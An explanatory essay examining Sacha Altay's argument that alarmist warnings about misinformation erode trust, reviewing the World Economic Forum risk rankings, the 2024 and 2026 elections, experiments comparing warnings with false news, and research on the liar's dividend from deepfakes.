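# Sacha Altay's argument that alarm about misinformation erodes trust

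## Altay's argument and the World Economic Forum's 2024 ranking

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Both words became common in politics after 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union, the United States elected Donald Trump, and many observers blamed false stories online for the results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people also worried that AI would let anyone produce convincing falsehoods cheaply. These include deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images that someone has made or altered with AI.

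Some researchers think that people worry more about misinformation than the evidence justifies, and that the worry itself does some harm. One of them is Sacha Altay, an experimental psychologist who has been a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Zurich since 2023 and previously worked at the Reuters Institute in Oxford. He publishes as Altay but is listed as Sacha Yesilaltay on his 2026 *Curriculum Vitae*.

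### The argument

Altay went through the whole argument in an interview with the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, DW Akademie's *Disinformation*. The interview carries no date, but he mentions the Israel-Hamas war in it, so it comes from October 2023 or later. In outline:

1. Most people in Western democracies come across little misinformation. It makes up a tiny part of what they read and watch, partly because most of them take little interest in news or politics at all.
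2. The misinformation they do see has at most a small effect on what they do. People pick sources they already agree with, and often use a false story to justify a view they held before they saw it.
3. Journalists and policy makers nonetheless tell the public that misinformation is everywhere and that it works. (A public message that overstates how common or how influential misinformation is will be called an alarmist narrative from here on.)
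4. People who hear that there is a lot of false information about become more sceptical, and their scepticism extends to reliable news, meaning news from outlets with a record of accuracy.
5. So the warnings have a cost.

Low exposure to misinformation matters to this argument because, when false stories are rare, the stories people reject out of general suspicion are almost all true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person sees 1,000 stories, 20 of them false, and would normally believe them all. If a warning makes them reject one in ten, true or false alike, they reject 2 false stories and 98 true ones. A warning could still be worth giving if it made people much better at picking out the false stories, or if believing one false story did far more damage than rejecting one true one. In the interview, Altay made the same point about training people to spot manipulation. He suspects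 it works mostly by making them doubt everything, which is a bad tradeoff for people who rarely see misinformation. Experiments can test whether warnings have this indiscriminate effect.

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's (2025) essay on AI and elections, bases its claim that exposure to misinformation is low on a review by Budak and colleagues. The review found low exposure to false and inflammatory content, with most of it concentrated among a narrow fringe of people who look for it. Altay also told DW Akademie that Americans visited untrustworthy websites less in 2020 than in 2016. He acknowledged that researchers have little access to most social media data, struggle to analyse video on TikTok or YouTube, and know very little about misinformation on television and radio. The evidence of low exposure therefore covers only the places researchers have been able to study. He also limits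 the claim to most Western democracies, and allows that misinformation may be more common in parts of the Global South, where people may have no strong press to rely on.

Simon and Altay cite research on political advertising to argue that misinformation has small effects. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout. These studies are large and careful, but they examined advertising from senders whom viewers can identify, and much of it was accurate. The results may not apply to misinformation, and other researchers dispute how small its effects are.

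### How firmly he puts it

Altay writes confidently about misinformation itself. In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) held that alarmist narratives keep gaining ground "despite evidence that its prevalence and impact are overstated". He is more careful about how the alarm affects its audience. An early step in the argument that alarm erodes trust is that people come to think misinformation is more common. In another 2023 paper, Altay and Alberto Acerbi treated that rise as something that "remains to be proven".

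In the interview, Altay said that alarmist narratives "may also have the unintended consequence of reducing trust in the news". He then said, without the "may", that people who hear that there is a lot of false information become more sceptical even of reliable information. This is the firmest version of the claim in the interview, and he cited no study for it there. It also combines media trust and belief in true news, which researchers measure separately. Media trust is how far people say they trust news organisations or the news in general, while belief in true news is how far they accept particular true items. A person can tell a pollster that the media lie and still believe most of what the evening bulletin reports.

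Altay's essay with Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, came out in July 2025 and is more cautious still. They write in a heading that alarm about AI "could reduce trust and satisfaction with democracy", so the trust in question is mainly trust in elections. Roughly, they argue that some voters who hear that AI is manipulating elections conclude that other voters have been fooled, and so doubt a result that AI may not have affected, or stop seeing the point of voting. They add that alarm may also lead people to think AI has compromised trustworthy media, but say the effect on mainstream outlets is unclear. They cite Thorson, who found that alarmist coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news, which is nearly the opposite of what would support the argument.

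Altay's most recent statement is *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions*, which *New Media & Society* published online in April 2026. A preprint with the same opening, *How Effective Are Interventions Against Misinformation?*, has a fuller abstract. In that abstract, Altay promises five arguments and gives three as examples: exposure to misinformation is lower than people believe, people are less gullible than others assume, and misinformation often reflects social and political problems instead of causing them. None of the three concerns the effect of warnings on trust.

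Altay does not make the much stronger claim, in the interview or in the 2025 essay, that alarm erodes trust *more than misinformation does*. In the essay, he and Simon concede two points that weigh against it. They write that they do not want to be alarmist about alarmism, because its effects will be small compared with the structural causes behind decades of falling trust in institutions and news media. They also think it "entirely possible" that overreacting to the risks of AI does less harm, on average and in the long run, than underreacting. Given these concessions, a reader could accept the whole argument and still think the warnings were worth it.

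### The Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly meeting at Davos, publishes a *Global Risks Report* each January. For the 2024 edition, it surveyed 1,490 experts from universities, business, government, international bodies and civil society in the autumn of 2023. They rated how severe the impact of each of 34 risks would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten. "Misinformation and disinformation", which the Forum treats as a single risk, ranked first over two years, just ahead of extreme weather, and fifth over ten years, behind four environmental risks.

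The Forum also asked respondents which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Some 53% picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", second to extreme weather at 66%. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a different risk on the main list, and respondents ranked it near the bottom in the short term. The Forum linked the danger of misinformation to elections, since close to three billion people were due to vote over the following two years, and warned that governments might respond to false information with censorship.

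| Edition | Experts surveyed | Misinformation and disinformation, two years | The same, ten years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | The same, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | 1st | 5th | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | over 900 | 1st | 5th | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | over 1,300 | 2nd | 4th | 30th | 5th |

In the 2026 edition geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools between rival states, took first place over two years.

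All of these figures are based on what experts expect. The Forum did not measure how much false information people saw or how it affected them. It defines the risk as persistent false information that spreads widely and shifts public opinion significantly towards distrust of facts and authority. Respondents were therefore rating the severity of something harmful by definition, and could give it a high score while still thinking that most false stories online have little reach or effect. A risk can also rank first by a very small margin. The ranking is good evidence that influential people were worried in late 2023 and again a year later, but weak evidence of how common misinformation is or what effect it has.

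Simon and Altay use the ranking in the first way. Their essay's introduction says that leading voices from politics, business and the media twice listed adverse outcomes of AI, together with mis- and disinformation, as having a potentially severe impact within two years. They also cite two surveys. In one, 84% of people across eight countries were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content, and in the other, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Their summary of the Forum's findings is a little loose, since its respondents put misinformation at the top over two years but AI's adverse outcomes 29th and 31st.

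Altay does not claim in the essay or the interview that the ranking lowered anyone's trust. To support that claim, a researcher would have to show that ordinary people heard about the ranking, and that those who did came to trust or believe reliable news less than similar people who did not. The ranking is therefore at most an example of the kind of message Altay worries about, and only if it overstated the danger. Researchers can check whether it did, at least roughly, by looking at the elections that followed.

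### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Countries with nearly half the world's population had elections in 2023 and 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* gathers low counts of AI misinformation from many of them. In India, Garimella and Chauchard examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, about 1%. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections together. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of the examples of election misinformation it tracked. People who wanted to mislead mostly took real pictures or quotations out of context, which they could do for free.

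Counts like these include only what someone noticed, so they would miss a deepfake good enough to escape detection. A single item can also matter if the timing is right, which is why Slovakia comes up so often. Two days before its 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling explain the result better, but they call the effect of the clip unclear. Overall, they judge that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on elections, but not subtler ones.

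They also raise the possibility that the warnings helped, which would weaken their own case. If the alarm led platforms, newsrooms and election officials to prepare for AI fakes, the low counts in 2024 are partly a result of that alarm and cannot prove it was exaggerated.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because AI content was no longer scarce. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, against about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Much of this material was not labeled as AI-generated. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11".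 After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a higher total and reported that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Even the higher total is small next to the $15 billion or more that the whole 2024 cycle cost.

The warnings also returned, with The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appearing a month before the vote. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts feared fakes would make voters doubt what was real. Altay worries that talk about fakes will have the same effect.

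Afterwards, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the ads had failed. The Republicans, whose side had paid for most of them, lost up and down the ballot, and James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. These results fit Altay's view that persuasion is hard, but they don't measure the ads' effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the Republicans' defeat had many possible causes. Measuring the effect would require comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

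AI also reached voters outside paid advertising. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Contact through search engines may have been wider and less deliberate. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details through a search engine's AI summary. Kevin Greene of Princeton University, whose work Bode and Groome describe, tested chatbots and such summaries on when, where and how to vote, and on who is eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95%, and was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. So possibly many people were getting answers from tools that were occasionally wrong, though no one was trying to deceive them. People alarmed about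 deepfakes tend to overlook this kind of misinformation, and counts of viral fakes don't include it.

In 2024 Altay and Simon could say both that AI misinformation was rare and that it would persuade few people. After 2026 the first claim is much harder to maintain for American political advertising, so the argument there depends on the second. Neither election year produced clear evidence of the severe harm that the Forum's respondents had expected, at least from AI and in election results. But the question they answered covered every kind of false information in every country, including places where Altay himself would not assume that exposure is low.

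### Why alarm spreads

Simon and Altay offer several reasons why so many people might overestimate the danger. Technology companies gain when others think their products are powerful, bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones, and politicians want to be seen to act. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that some people who raise the alarm have seen digital tools do real damage in their own countries.

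Altay's more psychological explanation is the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself. He and Acerbi tested it in their 2023 paper *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*. They ran two surveys in the United Kingdom and repeated both in the United States, with about 300 people in each. Participants rated how dangerous they thought online misinformation was, how vulnerable they were to it, and how vulnerable other people were. They also answered questions about such things as their attitude to new technology and their sensitivity to threats.

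Altay and Acerbi found that the gap between how vulnerable participants thought other people were to misinformation and how vulnerable they thought they were themselves predicted perceived danger better than anything else measured. The perceived vulnerability of distant others mattered more than that of friends and family. Participants who believed that social problems have clear causes and simple solutions also tended to worry more, though this association was weak. Those who worried more were more willing to like and share alarmist narratives.

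These are correlations in modest samples. People who already think misinformation is dangerous may infer that it fools strangers, since they do not feel fooled themselves. The surveys cannot distinguish this from Altay's preferred explanation, in which a low opinion of strangers comes first. The third-person effect also does not show that the worry is mistaken, because some people are easier to mislead than others. The effect could plausibly apply to the Forum's experts, who had to judge how false information affects whole populations of people they will never meet, but Altay and Acerbi surveyed members of the British and American public.

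## Do warnings lower trust more than false news does?

Altay does not claim that alarm erodes trust more than misinformation does, but others have raised the possibility. In a 2026 lecture called *The Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Emma Hoes, a political scientist at the University of Zurich who has worked with Altay, argued that news coverage of misinformation lowers trust in the sources people need to check false claims.

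To find out whether warnings do more harm than false news, researchers would have to measure the same outcome after each, such as belief in true news, trust in the media or satisfaction with democracy. They would also have to compare similar groups of people, ideally by randomly assigning who sees what. Finally, they would have to weight the effects by how often people encounter warnings and false news in ordinary life, because a false story that badly misleads a few readers could matter less overall than a warning that makes millions of people slightly more suspicious.

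The hardest part is probably weighting false news and warnings by how much of each people see. Using figures from Acerbi, Altay and Mercier's *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Hoes puts unreliable news at about 5% of the news people consume in Western democracies and about 0.15% of all the media they consume. Warnings are harder to count. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues found that 1,979 articles in major American newspapers mentioned "fake news", "misinformation" or "disinformation" in 2010, and 9,012 did in 2017. These counts don't show how many people read the articles or how many of the articles were warnings.

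### General distrust and better discernment

Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. If belief in both falls by the same amount, discernment doesn't change and people have only become more distrustful in general. If belief in false items falls more, people have become better at telling the two apart, although they also believe true items somewhat less.

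Most people are already fairly good at telling true news from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.) They were also somewhat better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Since participants already erred towards doubt, a warning that only adds doubt makes this error worse.

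In the autumn of 2022, Hoes and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, with about 2,000 people in each. Participants looked at two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on their group, they saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, in a version that resembled current practice or one that the researchers hoped would do less damage. There was also a control group. Everyone then rated three true statements and two invented false ones on a scale from 1 to 4, and said how much they trusted seven institutions, including journalists and traditional media.

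In the United States, ordinary coverage of misinformation lowered trust in true and false statements almost equally: ratings of the false ones fell by 0.14 points and ratings of the true ones by 0.13, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Fact-checks that named whoever had made the false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and ratings of true ones by only 0.11. Both versions of the fact-checks improved Americans' discernment, and no other treatment did. In Poland, ordinary coverage worsened discernment because it lowered belief in the true statements without clearly lowering belief in the false ones. In Hong Kong, no treatment had a statistically significant effect, possibly because the sample was younger.

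This is good evidence for one step in Altay's argument, that talk about misinformation can make people doubt true information. Other results from the same experiment support his argument less. Most of the treatments did not change trust in institutions in any of the three places, and when the researchers went back to the American participants a week later, the effects on belief had disappeared.

The revised news coverage is also awkward for Altay's argument. It described misinformation as not widespread, but it still lowered Americans' belief in true statements by 0.13 points, just as the ordinary version did. If that result is right, the damage may come from merely raising the subject rather than from exaggerating it. More than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the message, so the reassurance may have been too faint, but the results were the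 same among those who passed.

### Alarming and balanced articles

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested the effect of alarm more directly. They wrote two news-style articles that drew on the same academic studies. One stressed the dangers of disinformation, while the other added research showing that false stories reach few people and do little to persuade them. In May 2022, they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read the alarming article, the balanced article or no article.

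The alarming article raised people's rating of how big a problem made-up news is by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The increase was smaller, which makes sense because people who read no article already rated the problem at 5.6, leaving little room to go higher. The alarming article also lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and raised support for tighter restrictions on online speech by about the same amount. It had no clear effect on willingness to accept election results, support for open debate, or support for democracy as a system. The balanced article affected none of these.

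The fall in satisfaction is what Simon and Altay worried about in their 2025 essay, and this experiment is the best support for that worry, though not strong support. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.01 to 0.37 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also did not measure media trust or belief in true news.

They expect small effects like these to build up as people hear repeated warnings. That could happen, but the fading that Hoes and colleagues saw makes it less certain, since the effect of each warning might wear off before the next one arrives. Neither team tested repeated warnings.

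It is also unclear how much balanced warnings help. *Striking the balance between fake and real* describes an experiment in which 1,105 Americans saw either traditional warnings about misinformation or balanced ones that also described honest information as abundant. Overall, neither kind changed how well participants told true information from false, and any drop in belief in accurate information appeared only under some conditions.

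### When coverage raises trust

Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, got the contrary result that Simon and Altay mention in their essay. She first analysed more than 800 articles about misinformation from four major outlets and found that most blamed social media. She then compared people who saw headlines about misinformation, such as "Google Announces Plan to Combat Spread of Fake News", with people who saw headlines about elections and with a control group. Those who saw the misinformation headlines trusted the media more, and their political trust did not change.

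In a second experiment, Thorson found that coverage of misinformation raised trust in print news and lowered trust in news on social media. A third, exploratory study suggested that this was because reading about misinformation made people think more about journalists' professional habits, such as checking facts and relying on credible sources, and worry less about bias.

The same sort of coverage can lower belief in true statements and raise trust in newspapers, possibly because people who hear about misinformation become wary of unsourced claims and rely more on sources they know. This would look like harm in an experiment that measures belief in unsourced statements, but like a benefit in one that measures trust in newspapers. The headlines may also matter, since a report that Google is dealing with fake news might reassure as many people as it alarms.

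Lower trust in news on social media is not clearly a loss, because some of that news deserves less trust. But reliable outlets publish there too, and people who dismiss everything in their feed will dismiss them as well.

### Experiments on false news

Altay has also tested whether false news itself lowers trust. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two online experiments in which 2,735 Americans rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Each person was randomly assigned a set in which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% of the headlines were false. The 2023 preprint by Altay and colleagues reports 49,158 ratings, or about 18 headlines per person, so each person saw between 3 and 15 false ones. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news.

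All participants did the same rating task, so the task cannot explain the differences between groups. But even in the group that saw the fewest false headlines, the false share was more than three times the 5% that Hoes gives for ordinary news consumption, and hardly anyone in a Western democracy gets news that is 83% false. The experiments show that a lot of false news can erode media trust, but they are weaker evidence about the amounts that most people see.

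A falsehood's effect on trust also depends on its source. In *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, a single error by a news outlet lowered trust in that outlet and made people more sceptical of the media in general, including outlets that seem to be on the opposite side. A mistake in a respected newspaper might therefore harm trust more than a hoax on a website its readers never took seriously.

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, went beyond surveys and worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German daily. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. The first showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones were AI-generated. The second used only real photographs and asked which countries they were taken in. On average, readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly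 and 88% of the geography questions.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. Trust in the news outlets and social media platforms on the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. The drop for the newspaper was about 0.02 points, from 2.9 out of 3.

Readers' behavior was different. The researchers could track about 6,000 readers, and those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz. The extra visits came from people who already read the paper a lot, and after the first five days the difference was no longer clear. Five months later, though, the share who still had a subscription was about one percentage point higher in the AI group. Because few subscribers leave in five months, that meant about a third fewer cancellations.

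Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When AI makes all news harder to trust, an outlet that is good at checking pictures loses some trust but becomes more valuable, because the alternatives get worse faster. If they are right, people can report less trust in a survey while relying more on reliable news, which is not the outcome Altay fears. However, the readers were mostly paying customers of a respected paper, and people without that attachment might stop following the news. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample and found no effect on concern or trust.

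The quiz was closer to a warning that readers could test for themselves than to false news. It was partly an exposure to fakes, since the AI group saw AI-made pictures and the control group did not. But nobody passed the pictures off as news, and the questions told readers to look for fakes. The researchers designed the quiz to make people aware of how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-made ones. Concern rose by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale among readers who found the questions hard, and by only 0.08 among the others. This suggests that struggling with the quiz mattered more than seeing the pictures, although readers who find such a quiz hard may differ from the rest in other ways.

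To separate the effect of warnings from that of false news, researchers would need one group that sees fakes without knowing it and another that hears about fakes without seeing any. Also, most readers could not tell which pictures were fake, so the quiz did not exaggerate the problem and was not alarmist in Altay's sense.

### Studies that compare the two

At least two teams have tested warnings and false news in the same experiment. For *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023), Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme recruited 1,305 Americans in January 2022. Each participant read one of five texts: a false article, the same article followed by a fact-check, a warning that misinformation was everywhere, a message explaining that it was fairly rare, or, in the control group, a text about the restoration of a painting. Everyone then rated the credibility of four true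 headlines, shown without sources, from 0 to 100.

Both the false article and the warning significantly lowered these ratings compared with the control group, but the false article followed by a fact-check did not. The reassuring message made no difference compared with the painting, but its readers rated the true headlines higher than people who had read the warning or the false article.

For half the participants, the false article denied that humans cause climate change, and the four true headlines that followed were all about climate change and consistent with human causes. A reader who believed the article would naturally doubt those headlines without becoming more suspicious of news in general. For the other half, the article claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media, and the headlines covered several topics. The effect of the false article came mainly from the climate half. So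 the effects of the false article and the warning may look alike but have different causes, a specific false belief for the article and a more general suspicion for the warning. Van der Meer and colleagues do not assess which does society more harm.

The other comparison is by Hoes, Gessler and colleagues (2025), in *(Media Attention to) Misinformation Can Undermine Trust in Scientists*. They showed 1,670 Americans mock social media posts that contained either misinformation or news coverage of it. According to the preprint's abstract, both increased false beliefs, but neither lowered trust in the media, professors or scientists. This is the most direct test of the strong claim about trust, and it doesn't support either side.

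| Outcome | After warnings or coverage of misinformation | After false news |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in true news | Hoes and colleagues: ordinary coverage lowered it by 0.13 points out of 4 in the US and Poland, with no clear effect in Hong Kong. Van der Meer and colleagues: lower | Van der Meer and colleagues: lower, mainly on climate change |
| Media trust | Hoes, Gessler and colleagues: no fall. Thorson: higher for print, lower for social media | Hoes, Gessler and colleagues: no fall. Altay and colleagues: lower as the share of false headlines rose |
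| Satisfaction with democracy | Jungherr and Rauchfleisch: 0.19 points lower out of 7 | Not measured in these experiments |

None of these experiments shows that warnings do more damage than false news. Both can lower belief in true news. The evidence that false news lowers trust in the media is somewhat stronger than the evidence that warnings do, but it comes from exposing people to unrealistically large amounts of false news.

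Surveys that follow people over time get closer to ordinary life. Hoes, Gessler and colleagues also tracked the browsing of 804 Americans and surveyed them repeatedly. Visits to untrustworthy websites and exposure to news coverage of misinformation both predicted lower trust in scientists. The results for trust in the media and professors were less consistent. *Misinformation in action*, which also combined surveys with browsing records, linked exposure to fake news with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties. Among moderates and conservatives, the same exposure was associated with higher confidence in political institutions.

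These patterns don't show what causes what. People who already distrust scientists may look for websites that agree with them, and people who are losing confidence in the media may take more interest in stories about misinformation. With repeated surveys, researchers can check whether trust fell before or after the exposure. But they can't rule out that something else, such as a politician attacking both scientists and journalists, led people to those pages and also lowered their trust.

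In the browsing that Hoes, Gessler and colleagues tracked, false news and warnings about it were both relatively rare. This gives little support to the idea that people meet warnings so much more often that even a weak effect of warnings would add up to more. But the data covers only what people did online, and someone who never clicks on an article about misinformation may still hear about it on television every week.

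## Deepfake warnings and the liar's dividend

Warnings about deepfakes could help people escape blame for things they really said or did, a harm that general warnings about misinformation mostly don't cause. In a 2019 article, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this problem the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

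The liar's dividend starts when people learn, from the news or from fakes they have seen, that a computer can make a convincing video of something that never happened. Then a genuine recording embarrasses a politician, who says it is a deepfake. Some viewers doubt the recording because they know such fakes exist. Others still half believe it but take the denial as a reason to keep supporting the politician.

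Chesney and Citron predicted that educating the public about deepfakes would increase the liar's dividend, because a liar's denial becomes more believable as more people understand how good the fakes are. They shared Altay's worry that warnings can backfire, although they thought deepfakes were a serious danger in themselves.

Politicians were calling genuine evidence fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives two examples from 2017. Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were authentic.

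In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own pictures of it, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), an American think tank. One viral post argued that the picture must be fake because the side of the plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. The Atlantic Council found it ironic that people called a real image fake after months of warnings about AI deception.

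The case only partly fits Chesney and Citron's description, because the photograph was good publicity for Trump's opponent, not evidence of wrongdoing by him. It was also easy to check, unlike a recording made in private with no other witnesses. Nobody measured whether the months of warnings had made the claim more believable.

### Does a false denial pay?

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with a total of 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but some in the first and fourth experiments watched the video. In the control group, the politician said nothing in response. The other participants saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician. In one version,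 the politician said that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation about, and in another, the politician blamed opponents.

The researchers combined four questions about whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, for the two experiments that included video.

| Scandal and denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
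|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody can know" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, opponents to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "nobody can know" | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, opponents to blame | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Politicians who falsely deny written reports make modest but politically useful gains in support. In the first experiment, 44% of participants said they would not support the politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34% after a false denial. Even supporters of the other party were less opposed to the politician after a false denial.

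The evidence that the denials worked by changing what people believed is weaker. Belief that the politician had made the remark fell only in the fifth experiment, which used a more precise question, and there it fell from 44% to about 35%. No experiment found a fall in media trust, though trust was already low, at 23 to 33% in the control groups. So a false denial can help a politician without doing the wider damage to trust that concerns Altay.

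In the third experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the "nobody can know" response with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The "nobody can know" response earned more support than the apology, but they describe it only as "at least as effective" as the plain denial. If politicians can do about as well by saying "that's not true", public worry about fakes may not help them much.

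Schiff and colleagues could not tell why denials worked against video only in the fourth experiment. Greater awareness of deepfakes may have helped, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth. But the fourth experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different survey company.

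In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that video was more vulnerable than Schiff and colleagues had found, because half of the videos in that earlier study were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe things they have seen before. In early 2024, the three University of Würzburg researchers showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

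Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, a large difference. Their belief that someone had manipulated the video was also 0.9 points stronger. Trust in the media again did not differ between the groups.

However, Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied being drunk. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so the gap may reflect the harm done by apologizing as much as the benefit of lying. Their analysis attributes only about a sixth of the gap to doubts about the video. Most participants were students, and none could vote for either politician. The experiment is a good reason to stop assuming that false denials can't work against video evidence, but it doesn't show how much a politician gains by falsely calling a video a deepfake.

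### Warnings and real footage

The experiments on denials do not test the first stage of the mechanism, in which people learn about deepfakes. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments from 2020 that tested this stage.

In the first experiment, researchers filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. They randomly assigned 1,396 Americans to watch the real video or the deepfake, with or without a warning above it. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say that this video was fake.

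Participants who saw no warning could not tell the deepfake from the real video. The warning raised participants' suspicion that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when it was fake, and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, so the warning seems to have made participants more distrustful in general without helping them tell the videos apart.

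The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning increased the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also led fewer of them to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, a drop of 14 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a warning can make people reject a true recording, at least briefly. But the warning appeared directly above the video, while someone who reads an article about deepfakes might not see a disputed clip for weeks. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how long the suspicion lasts. They call their message alarmist, though everything in it was true. As with general coverage of misinformation, raising the subject without exaggeration may be enough to cause doubt.

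Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, separated the warning from the news participants judged and found a smaller effect. In November 2023, they showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened.

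Participants who saw the Putin video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, an increase of roughly four percentage points if people otherwise call about half the items fake. The increase applied to true and false items alike, and participants became no better at telling them apart. A second analysis of the same answers found no significant difference between the groups, so the result is fairly fragile.

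Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Their paper, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Altay and Gilardi attribute it to readers assuming that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

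A politician who says "that's AI" is putting such a label on the evidence, though with an obvious motive. If a neutral label lowers belief in a true headline only a little, the same words from an accused politician might lower it even less, except among people who already trust that politician. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels made no difference to how persuasive policy arguments were, although most participants believed the labels. Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a recording of a scandal is only evidence if it is real.

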